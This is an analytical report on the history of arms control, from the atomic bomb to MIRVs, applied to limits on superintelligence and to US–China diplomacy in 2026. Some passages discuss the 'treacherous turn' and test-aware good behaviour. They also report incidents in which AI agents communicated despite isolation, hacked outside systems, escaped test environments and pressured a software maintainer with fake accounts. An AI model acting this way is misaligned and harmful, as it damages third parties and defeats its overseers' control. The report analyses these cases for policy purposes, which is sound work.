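- Detection from a distance might not always work, and Moscow would never accept inspectors.
- If the United States built the bomb first, it might frighten the Soviet Union into a disarmament agreement.

In October Acheson and Defense Secretary Robert Lovett dismissed the panel's proposal, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers. Truman never saw the proposal. He wanted to avoid a test just before the presidential election, but advisers at the Atomic Energy Commission told him that a brief postponement would be too wasteful. The test went ahead on 1 November and obliterated the island where it took place.

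Nitze's third argument resembles Aschenbrenner's case for building a lead in AI and then offering China a deal. The American lead on the hydrogen bomb produced no such deal. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear device in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, twenty months after the first American bomb that an aircraft could carry. Galison and Bernstein report that the physicist Herbert York later cited this gap as evidence of a missed opportunity, since the United States had been further ahead than it feared. An essay in The New York Review of Books also suggests that an opportunity may have been missed, noting that neither government ever asked the other whether there was an alternative. But the Soviet programme was already under way, and Stalin might have refused a deal or cheated on it.

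Edward Teller, the physicist who campaigned hardest for the hydrogen bomb, wrote to his colleague Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that international control might be more stable once people knew the full extent of the danger. The next decade gave this view little support. In March 1954 an American test called Bravo exploded with nearly twice the predicted force. Its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died. President Eisenhower, worried by the protests that followed, considered a halt to testing, but his defence secretary, his military chiefs and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission advised against it, and in June he agreed with them. The United States did not agree to a limited test ban until 1963.

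### Missiles with several warheads

When the SALT talks on strategic arms began in November 1969, the United States had flight-tested MIRVs, missiles that could send each of several warheads to a different target, but the Soviet Union had not. A ban on further tests might have stopped both countries from deploying reliable MIRVs, and each could have monitored the other's tests from a distance. Once testing was complete, satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried.

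In April 1970 the United States offered to ban the testing and deployment of missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), but insisted on on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union was almost certain to refuse. The Soviet Union offered to ban production and deployment but allow testing, so that it could catch up. Neither side tried hard to reach a compromise. The Pentagon wanted MIRVs to overwhelm Soviet missile defences and to cover more targets without building more missiles. President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, were reluctant to give up a technology in which the United States led. The United States began deploying MIRVs that June.

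The ABM Treaty of 1972 restricted the missile defences that MIRVs were meant to defeat, but the Americans already had a working weapon and saw no reason to give it up. The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and soon put them on missiles that were larger than the American ones and could carry more warheads. These threatened the United States' land-based missiles, and Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of MIRVs.

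In each of these failures, the American government was ahead, or believed it could stay ahead, and preferred keeping its lead to accepting a shared limit. The Soviet Union never received a serious offer to limit the atomic bomb before Hiroshima or the hydrogen bomb before the first test. These cases are therefore good evidence of how a leading state behaves, but much weaker evidence of whether its rival would have agreed to a limit.

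### The Hague declarations

States tried to limit weapons in advance before nuclear physics existed. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study for the Center for a New American Security, examines attempts to limit weapons going back to antiquity. In 1867 the Russian army modified an exploding bullet, meant for blowing up ammunition stores, so that it would also explode inside a person. Russia then invited other European powers to ban such bullets, which they did in 1868. Armies now use some small explosive and tracer rounds that violate the wording of the ban, but they have seldom used bullets intended to explode in the body.

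In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague adopted declarations banning three more weapons: bullets that expand in the body, projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas, and, for five years, bombs dropped from balloons. Most armies have kept to the ban on expanding bullets, although police forces use them. In 1907 governments renewed the balloon ban and prohibited bombing undefended towns from the air. Within a month or so of the start of the First World War, Germany had bombed a Belgian city from an airship, and soon both sides were bombing cities.

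The gas ban failed during the First World War. At Ypres in April 1915, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and released 170 tons of chlorine. Germany argued that this was legal because the declaration covered only projectiles, though it had already fired gas shells twice without much effect. Britain and France condemned the attack and then used gas themselves. By the end of the war, the armies had fired 66 million gas shells.

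In the Second World War the major powers had large stocks of gas but hardly used it in battle. Scharre and Lamberth think this was mainly because of what armies had learned in the First World War. In 1915 gas looked as if it might break the stalemate, but it caused about 90,000 deaths, less than 1 percent of the war's total, and troops with masks could usually survive it. By 1939 commanders expected that using gas would bring retaliation without changing the outcome.

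This somewhat supports the view that states accept limits on a weapon only after experiencing it. But four years of gas warfare horrified people and also showed generals that gas was of little military use. Aerial bombing killed far more civilians, and armies kept doing it because they found it useful.

Scharre and Lamberth conclude that an early ban is more likely to last if it covers a weapon's purpose than if it depends on technical details that may change. The 1899 Hague declaration banned projectiles that spread poison gas but not canisters, which the delegates did not foresee. A limit on the computing power used to train AI would have a similar weakness if algorithms keep improving, because developers could build more capable systems without exceeding it.

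### Successful limits

Scharre and Lamberth explain the record by whether states want control and whether control is feasible. States' desire for control depends on how much military value they see in a weapon and how horrible or destabilising they find it. Control is more feasible when the rule is clear, states can obey it in practice, each can tell whether others are obeying, and few states need to agree. Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important influence. For example, states have mostly given up chemical weapons but not nuclear ones, which are more horrible.

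Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 to keep military activity out of Antarctica and to let one another inspect any station at any time. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 banned nuclear weapons fixed to the ocean floor beyond coastal waters. Each treaty had a simple rule and required the great powers to give up little, since missiles could still fly through space and submarines could still carry nuclear weapons.

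The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 banned the hostile use of techniques such as weather control if their effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe. The United States had seeded clouds over Vietnam to prolong the rains, with doubtful results. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers was adopted before any army had used them widely. It bans lasers designed to blind people permanently but allows "dazzlers", which blind them temporarily, so armies gave up little.

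The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is more ambitious, since it bans developing and stockpiling an entire class of weapon, but it has no inspections. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, explains that some powerful countries thought biological weapons less effective than other weapons they had, so checking compliance seemed less essential. The Soviet Union joined the treaty while building a large secret programme, which continued into the 1990s. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that defectors exposed the programme.

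The table compares these agreements with the three failures. The ratings of military value are this report's own judgements of how governments saw each weapon at the time.

| Weapon or place | Military value | Prior demonstration | Verification | Great-power compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Low | Used in colonial wars | None | Mostly kept |
| Gas projectiles, 1899 | Unknown | Almost none | None | Broken in the First World War |
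| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Unknown | Almost none | None | Lapsed, then ignored |
| Antarctica, 1959 | Low | None there | Open inspection | Kept |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Low | One-off tests in space | Mostly by states' own observation | No known breach |
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971 | Low | None there | Mostly by states' own observation | No known breach |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Low to moderate | Limited wartime use | None | Broken by the Soviet Union |
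| Missile defences, 1972 | Potentially high | Tests and early sites | Satellites | Mostly kept until the US left |
| Environmental modification, 1977 | Low | Cloud seeding | Complaints to the UN | No known breach |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Little or no battlefield use | None | Mostly kept |
| Atomic bomb, 1944–45 | Very high | None | Proposed international control | No agreement |
| Hydrogen bomb tests, 1952 | Very high | None | Detection from a distance | No agreement |
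| Missiles with several warheads, 1970 | High | Flight tests | Tests visible, warheads hidden | No agreement |

Attempts to limit weapons in advance have mostly succeeded when the weapons had little military value and failed when they had a lot, whether or not the weapons had already been demonstrated. The ABM Treaty is the main exception. A working missile defence could have let one superpower attack without fear of retaliation, yet both agreed to restrict such defences before either had built a nationwide one. Each expected the other to respond to a defence by adding missiles, so building one would be very expensive and might leave neither side safer. Both could also watch for cheating, because a nationwide defence needed enormous radars that took years to build. The Soviet Union did build one forbidden radar, and admitted it in 1989.

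Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument about superintelligence, that a bid for dominance provokes a response that leaves the bidder worse off. But the missile defences available in 1972 were expensive and unreliable, which made them easier to give up. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the American government concluded that it had more to gain from missile defence than from the limit.

Leicht treats the 2015 agreement with Iran as reactive because states already knew what nuclear weapons could do. By that standard, the successful Antarctic, space and seabed treaties were partly reactive too, even though nobody had yet put a nuclear weapon on the seabed in 1971. The exploding bullet and the blinding laser are better examples of states giving up weapons that nobody had yet used on a large scale, though neither could have decided a war.

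### Inspections that reveal too much

States reject some limits because the weapons have military value, but rivals also often fail to agree on limits that both would like. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute this failure to inspections, which can prove a state's compliance but also show a rival where that state is weak. Daley (2026) applies their argument to AI in *Proving the Negative*.

An agreement requires a level of access that both sides accept, and there may not be one. If one state has to see half of the other's plants to be confident that it is complying, and the other can't safely show more than a third, they will not agree even if both would prefer mutual limits. Goodwill won't solve this unless it changes how much access one side needs or the other can allow.

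The agreements in the table mostly avoided this difficulty. States had little to hide in Antarctica. Satellites could count missile silos without anyone entering them. Biological weapons were harder to check for, because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant may hold valuable commercial secrets. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect such information. Daley reports that disputes over export controls and research on biological defence also contributed to the failure of the talks.

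The 1952 proposal on hydrogen bomb tests shows that Coe and Vaynman's explanation has limits. Inspection hardly matters when a government wants a weapon more than it wants a limit on it, and the American government refused the proposal even though each side could have detected violations from outside the other's territory.

Daley places AI somewhere between missiles and biology. A large training cluster uses a lot of power and, like a missile silo, is hard to hide. But the same chips may serve a chatbot, a research project and an intelligence agency. An inspector checking whether a training run had stayed under a limit might also learn how fast the country could expand its computing and how its best laboratory works.

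Daley expects efforts to solve the problem to make parts of it worse. A country that fears spying will hand over less data. The missing data leaves doubts about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand stricter checks, and those checks revive the fear of spying. AI adds to the difficulty because a system that can find a secret training run in a mass of data can also find other secrets there. Daley wants monitors to report little more than whether a country has complied, in a form that the inspected country can check. He admits that nobody has shown this would work against a determined government.

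Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting something that outsiders can observe, even if it isn't the real concern. Cold War treaties sometimes restricted whole classes of missile because nobody could easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. The ceiling on training in the MIRI draft treaty is a similarly indirect limit.

### A count of 128 agreements

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* draws on a database at Uppsala University in Sweden that covers 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted the agreements by how compliance is checked. Under the strongest form of oversight, an independent body verifies what states do. Under weaker forms, states report on themselves or can only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements, or about fifty, had no oversight.

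States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s. One of the last two was New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces and expired in February 2026 without a successor.

The burst of agreements in the 1990s counts against the idea that rivals need a disaster before they will accept limits. It came as the Cold War ended, when relations between Washington and Moscow were unusually good. Wan and colleagues think verified agreements depend on mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. That is plausible, but a count of treaties by decade can't confirm it. Another possible reason, suggested by Scharre and Lamberth, is that successful agreements make later ones easier. If so, some of the 17 may have grown out of work done in the 1970s and 1980s.

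The figures also come from a blog post written after a two-day research event, and its categories are rough. Wan and colleagues list SALT among the achievements of an era of independent inspection, although the two superpowers checked compliance with their own satellites. Agreements can also hold without oversight. Governments have mostly kept the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no inspectors. States may leave out inspections because they can't agree on them, or because they care too little about the weapon to want them.

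### The difficulty of finding a rule

The database contains only agreements that states reached, so it leaves out Bohr's proposal and the plan to forgo the hydrogen bomb test, neither of which led to a signed text. Counting treaties therefore can't show how often attempts succeed. A list of failed attempts would also be incomplete. Historians know about the 1952 panel because its members were famous and its papers survived, even though Lovett suggested destroying them. Other officials may have raised similar ideas and dropped them after one discouraging meeting.

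Successful limits are also hard to recognize, because when a treaty prevents a disaster, people may conclude that the danger was never serious. Trager makes this point about the Biological Weapons Convention. Nobody can be sure what weapons states would have built without it, though he suspects that some leaders would have used them to intimidate their enemies. Sometimes there is no treaty to study. Scharre and Lamberth mention that both superpowers held back from pursuing anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without a formal agreement. Because disasters leave inquiries, memoirs and anniversaries, people looking for the causes of arms control will tend to find disasters.

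There are very few relevant cases. Bohr's appeal, the Franck Report, the 1952 proposal and the MIRV talks can be counted as four attempts to stop a valuable weapon early, and all four failed. If such attempts had a one in four chance of succeeding, four failures in a row would still happen about 32 percent of the time. If the chance were one in two, they would happen about 6 percent of the time. The four failures therefore rule out only a high rate of success.

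The four attempts weren't independent either. They all took place within 26 years, concerned nuclear weapons, and depended on the American government's attitude to the same rival. Two were about the same bomb. The four may be better evidence about the United States in the early nuclear age than about rivals in general.

Testing whether a shock is necessary would require comparing weapons of similarly high value, some with a shock and some without, and no good comparison group exists. The atomic bomb after Hiroshima had about as large a shock as one can imagine, and the Baruch Plan still failed. The record therefore better supports the claim that states rarely give up very valuable weapons than the claim that they do so only after a disaster. Much of the same evidence gives reason to doubt both that a crisis would produce limits on superintelligence and that states will agree to limits in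 advance.

### Which cases AI resembles

Scharre and Lamberth compare a ban on all military AI to a pledge in the late nineteenth century not to use industrial technology in war. Nobody could have kept such a pledge or even defined it, but states did restrict particular industrial weapons, and they could do the same with AI. A rule that humans must make the decision to use nuclear weapons resembles the seabed treaty, because it is simple and requires governments to give up something few of them want. Compliance would be harder to check, since outsiders can't see what software a state uses in its command system.

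A limit on the most powerful AI systems looks much more like the attempt to limit the hydrogen bomb in 1952. Governments expect the systems to have great military value, one country is ahead, and its officials fear that a rival would use any pause to catch up. Projects already under way are also hard to delay. Truman could not get a short delay to a single hydrogen bomb test, and AI companies have committed far more money to their next models than the Atomic Energy Commission had committed to that test.

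The economic value of AI makes these precedents even less encouraging. None of the weapons in the table earned large profits for civilian companies. The closest case is biotechnology, where commercial secrecy helped to defeat inspection even though governments had little military use for the banned weapons. An AI ceiling would have to overcome both commercial secrecy and military demand. Scharre and Lamberth see a small advantage in acting early because armies don't yet depend on a weapon nobody has built. But companies, investors and customers already depend on the technology that might lead to superintelligence.

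Superintelligence also differs from the hydrogen bomb in a way that favours restraint. The bomb was not going to escape its owner's control, so Nitze could argue that the United States would be safer with it than without it, whatever happened to the world as a whole. A government that believed it might lose control of a superintelligence would value it less as a weapon, and a ceiling would begin to look more like the ABM Treaty. Armies came to value gas less because they had used it for four years and it hadn't won the war. Before a superintelligence exists, governments could lower their estimate of its military value only by studying weaker systems or accepting an argument.

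## Whether AI warnings have moved governments

Weaker systems provided some of that evidence in 2026. AI agents attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower AI development, and the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious incidents. By early December, neither country had accepted a binding limit in response. Five months is a short time in diplomacy, but these events are the closest thing yet to a test of whether warnings about AI change what rival states do.

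### Visible and hidden failures

Some people expect early warnings because an AI system would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe on purpose. It would have to get hold of money or machines, conceal what it was doing, and judge correctly when it was strong enough to succeed. Current systems are so uneven in their abilities that one could easily try too soon and get caught. Companies also run so many copies of each model that even rare misbehaviour should turn up somewhere.

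The best-known counterargument is the "treacherous turn", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A system whose goals conflict with its developers' goals has good reason to behave well for as long as they can switch it off, so its good behaviour is no evidence that it is safe. Developers may accidentally make the problem worse. When they catch a model misbehaving, they usually retrain it until the misbehaviour stops. The retraining may have removed the fault or taught the model not to show it, and the test results could look the same either way.

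Both arguments could be right about different stages. Less capable systems would fail visibly for a while, more capable ones would do so less often, and governments could take the decline as proof that engineers had solved the problem. So visible failures now don't mean that another will come just before the dangerous one. A government that relies on warnings may have to act on an early one, when the damage is still small enough to dismiss.

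### How a warning can speed up a race

Even a clear warning helps only if leaders take it as a reason for restraint. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, an 84-kilogram satellite that did little except send out radio beeps. The rocket frightened Americans because it could have carried a nuclear warhead instead. President Eisenhower tried to calm the public, and in January 1958 he suggested to Moscow that both countries use space only for peaceful purposes. But within a year of the launch the United States had set up a defence research agency and a space agency, and Congress had voted money for science education. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a "missile gap" that turned out to favour the United States. Governments didn't agree to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit until 1967.

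In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model nearly as good as the best American ones, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, meaning that American companies should compete harder.

An AI incident can show both that developers don't control their systems and that the systems are powerful. The earlier example of a joint pause shows how the second effect can offset the first. In that example, a state that values a safe win at 1 and a catastrophe at −3 keeps the pause if it puts the risk from racing at 15 percent, but breaks it at 5 percent. Suppose an incident raises the state's estimate from 5 to 15 percent but also doubles the value it places on winning. The joint pause, which offers an even chance of a prize now worth 2, is worth 1. Racing alone is worth 0.85 × 0.9 × 2 − 0.15 × 3,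 or 1.08, so the state still races.

How governments react probably also depends on whose system fails. Sputnik was a rival's success, which is a natural reason to hurry. An accident in a country's own laboratory is much better evidence that its engineers aren't in control. If the accident happens in a rival's laboratory, a government can dismiss it as the other side's carelessness.

### Small tests of an imagined crisis

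A small experiment tested whether thinking about a crisis makes cooperation seem more likely. A researcher asked 42 people to estimate the chance of four kinds of US–China cooperation over the next hundred years. The participants came from a chat channel for readers of a forum where AI risk is a common topic. About half, chosen at random, first had to imagine being the American president. In the scenario, China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, and within days or weeks China would give it control of the country's systems, including the armed forces. The president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate military strike.

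| Event in the next 100 years | Without the scenario | After the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moves into a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates were higher in the group that read the scenario. A combined test gave a p-value of 0.040, which means that if the scenario had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 4 percent of the time. With so few participants, that is weak evidence. They were also guessing what governments would do over a century, which is very different from choosing under pressure. And because the questions covered only cooperation, the experiment can't show whether the scenario made people expect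 more cooperation in particular or more dramatic events of every kind, including war. Of those who read the scenario, 38 percent ordered the strike, or about eight people if the groups were equal.

Role-playing exercises come closer to real decisions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience running 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising over four years. Players act for governments and AI companies as the technology advances. They repeatedly reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust, and an unexpected crisis could dramatically change the course of a game.

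This fits the view that shocks matter, but it doesn't show which direction they usually push. The findings are the impressions of people who ran the sessions, and no comparison group played the same game without a crisis. The rules also reflect the designers' beliefs about how AI will develop, and players don't suffer the catastrophes they trigger. A small real incident is probably better evidence of how governments respond than many imagined ones.

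### The July incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. The following month METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them.

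The same month, in one of the UK government's AI Security Institute's own tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, the institute said that no harm had resulted. The test had given the model internet access and switched off its cybersecurity safeguards, so the incident doesn't show how the model would behave for ordinary users. But when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

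Newer Claude models attacked less in these replays and more often said they were being tested. Anthropic may have fixed much of the problem, or the models may have behaved better because they suspected a test. Either explanation would produce better behaviour, which is a small example of the difficulty Bostrom described.

Further disclosures had come out by the autumn. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a testing incident at Meta and four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission.

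History suggests that states respond better when they know what caused the harm, and in this case they knew more than usual. OpenAI didn't deny that its agents had broken in, and outside investigators had examined what the agents did. The harm was slight. Nobody died, no market collapsed, and no head of government had to make a decision within days.

### The slowdown proposal

Company staff reacted before their chief executives did. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement asking for tools to slow AI development, had 1,171 signatories. One of them, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. But common knowledge is easier to achieve among researchers than between governments, and neither the US nor the Chinese government had signed anything.

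Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had paused some of its AI training early in September. Then on Saturday 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. The main proposal fell well short of the industry-wide agreement to slow down that these events seemed to suggest.

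That proposal came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been helping to build its own successors, and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei accepted that it had done little economic damage, but argued that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

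He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every leading AI company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that its own employees have. They would check its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because competitors that coordinate can break the law.
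3. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that was possible, while taking the problem of verification seriously.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. The essay set no ceiling on training and gave no rate at which progress should slow. It said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) said Amodei had announced a precautionary slowdown, which fairly summarizes his aim but goes further than his promise.

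ABC News reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also cut back his company's development that month. He wrote, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". An outsider couldn't use this principle to tell whether OpenAI was complying.

As Amodei says, his reasons for slowing down are stronger than the arguments for a pause a few years ago. He thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, whereas current models show many of the relevant faults. An extra year or two could therefore produce useful knowledge. In the earlier example of a state with no rivals, waiting was valuable if it produced such knowledge. But Anthropic has rivals, and his essay assumes that only coordination can remove the pressure they exert.

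The evaluators nevertheless added something important, because someone with an employee's access can check whether a company is keeping a promise about how it trains its models, while an outsider testing a finished product cannot. The Chinese government would still have to trust American evaluators at American companies, and nobody had offered it a similar arrangement. By November, Amodei (2026) had reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators.

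### The September summit and the White House accord

On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. Xi Jinping arrived at the White House the next day. American and Chinese officials had discussed AI the weekend before as part of their trade consultations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) describes the talks as "candid, in-depth and constructive".

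The two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They published separate texts, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House called the new forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue and promised the next exchange "by November". China's State Council called it the AI Dialogue and promised the exchange "in November". "Super intelligence" was Trump's new name for all AI. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text included no such statement. The difference in names is harmless, but it suggests that the governments had settled little.

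Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear what kinds of incident would justify using the U.S.-China AI channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Some people compared the channel with the Cold War hotline, but the hotline agreement set out what each government had to do. EconoTimes pointed out in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that two months after the September summit, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

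The channel would still be useful if it worked. If AI agents from an American laboratory got into Chinese networks, a quick warning that this was an accident could prevent China from treating it as an attack. But like the agreements that followed Chernobyl, the channel does not slow development of the technology.

Earlier in September Trump told reporters "Whoever wins with AI wins", and at the summit he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who sees dangers in slowing AI development, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for global competition "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together".

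On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino, the accord asks companies that train and deploy the most advanced models for four layers of control:

- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into systems in ways nobody intended;
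- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of them.

The wording about models that break into systems seems to respond directly to the summer's incidents, but the accord created no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, while the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, treated it as finished. The text leaves room for later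 laws.

According to the same article, OpenAI also launched a range of more independent AI products that day, and The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. If that report is right, OpenAI's own staff saw the problem coming and could not change the company's plans. Governments are further from the evidence than those executives were.

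### The Shenzhen talks

In a speech in New York on 10 November, quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington wanted the next meeting to lead to an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also said the two governments should be under no illusions about their differences. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

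Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. They discussed superintelligence without defining it and agreed that "minimum guardrails" were needed, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump gave no details. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that on the same trip Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

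A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This was the most specific result of the talks, but Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released afterward contained it.

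The missing text matters more here than it would for the incident channel. The two countries had already said in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A rule for all military decisions would cover far more, including target selection and air defence, where armies want AI because it is faster than people. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike, or that one approved the software beforehand. Negotiators would normally settle the meaning in writing. Until they do, each government can believe it is complying, and neither can show that the other isn't.

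It is unclear whether the dialogue held its promised November session. On 17 November EconoTimes still described the talks as due. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen trade summit would advance the dialogue, and the two presidents did discuss AI there, so the governments may have counted that conversation as the session. Officials may also have met separately without announcing it. A leaders' meeting can do more than an experts' meeting to change what each country believes about the other's intentions. But the presidents are unlikely to have compared ways of testing models or decided what counts as a serious incident, which the September announcement had left to the dialogue.

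### The bills in Congress

Congress could bind American companies by law, which the accord did not do. By early December, members had put forward three major proposals, none of which had passed. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

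Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models caused to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, which comes closer to a binding slowdown than anything else in 2026. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

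In his November essay, Amodei asks for similar legislation, with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and rules on the overall pace of advanced AI. Yet he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he says, authoritarian states must not be allowed to build it first. So even the most prominent supporter of slower development among the companies isn't asking for what the MIRI treaty would do.

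A domestic law would be unilateral, and opponents will say that it helps China. It could also become the American half of a mutual limit. A government can't promise to restrain companies it has no power over, and the promise would be easier to believe if inspectors already knew how to check American laboratories. Many of the bills' requirements could serve either a domestic law or a mutual limit, but China would need its own approval rules and evaluators before Washington could rely on it to keep matching limits.

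The table sets the main responses against the three parts of a binding mutual constraint. "Mutual" here means between the United States and China.

| Response | Binding | Mutual | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators, September | No, a company promise | No | Largely, by the evaluators |
| Other companies' calls for a slower pace, September | No | No | No |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | No known legal obligation | Yes | No, the duties are undefined |
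| White House accord, September | No | No | Partly, by outside auditors |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November | No, and unwritten | Yes, by Bessent's account | No |
| Bills in Congress, not passed | On American companies, if passed | No | By US regulators, if passed |

The measures that involve China have no means of checking, while those with some means of checking involve only American companies.

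### China's view of American restraint

Chinese officials have been more willing than American ones to endorse international cooperation on AI safety. At the White House in September, Xi said the two countries should ensure AI was "always under human control". A few days later Beijing called the new dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same New York dinner as Bessent and urged both countries to make cooperation the main theme and manage their differences, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported.

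China gave up little by making these statements, and it has not offered to admit inspectors. One test of its sincerity would be to ask it to report failures at its own laboratories. The summer's best-known incidents all involved American models, so Chinese leaders have had less public evidence that their own developers could lose control of their models.

Beijing also has reasons to distrust American proposals. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China published that October, objects to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. Beijing could easily see the agreement among democracies in Amodei's second step as such a group. It could also see his plan as a request to stay behind, because he wants the United States to keep its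 export controls while seeking coordination with China, and he hopes that pacing would preserve the American lead.

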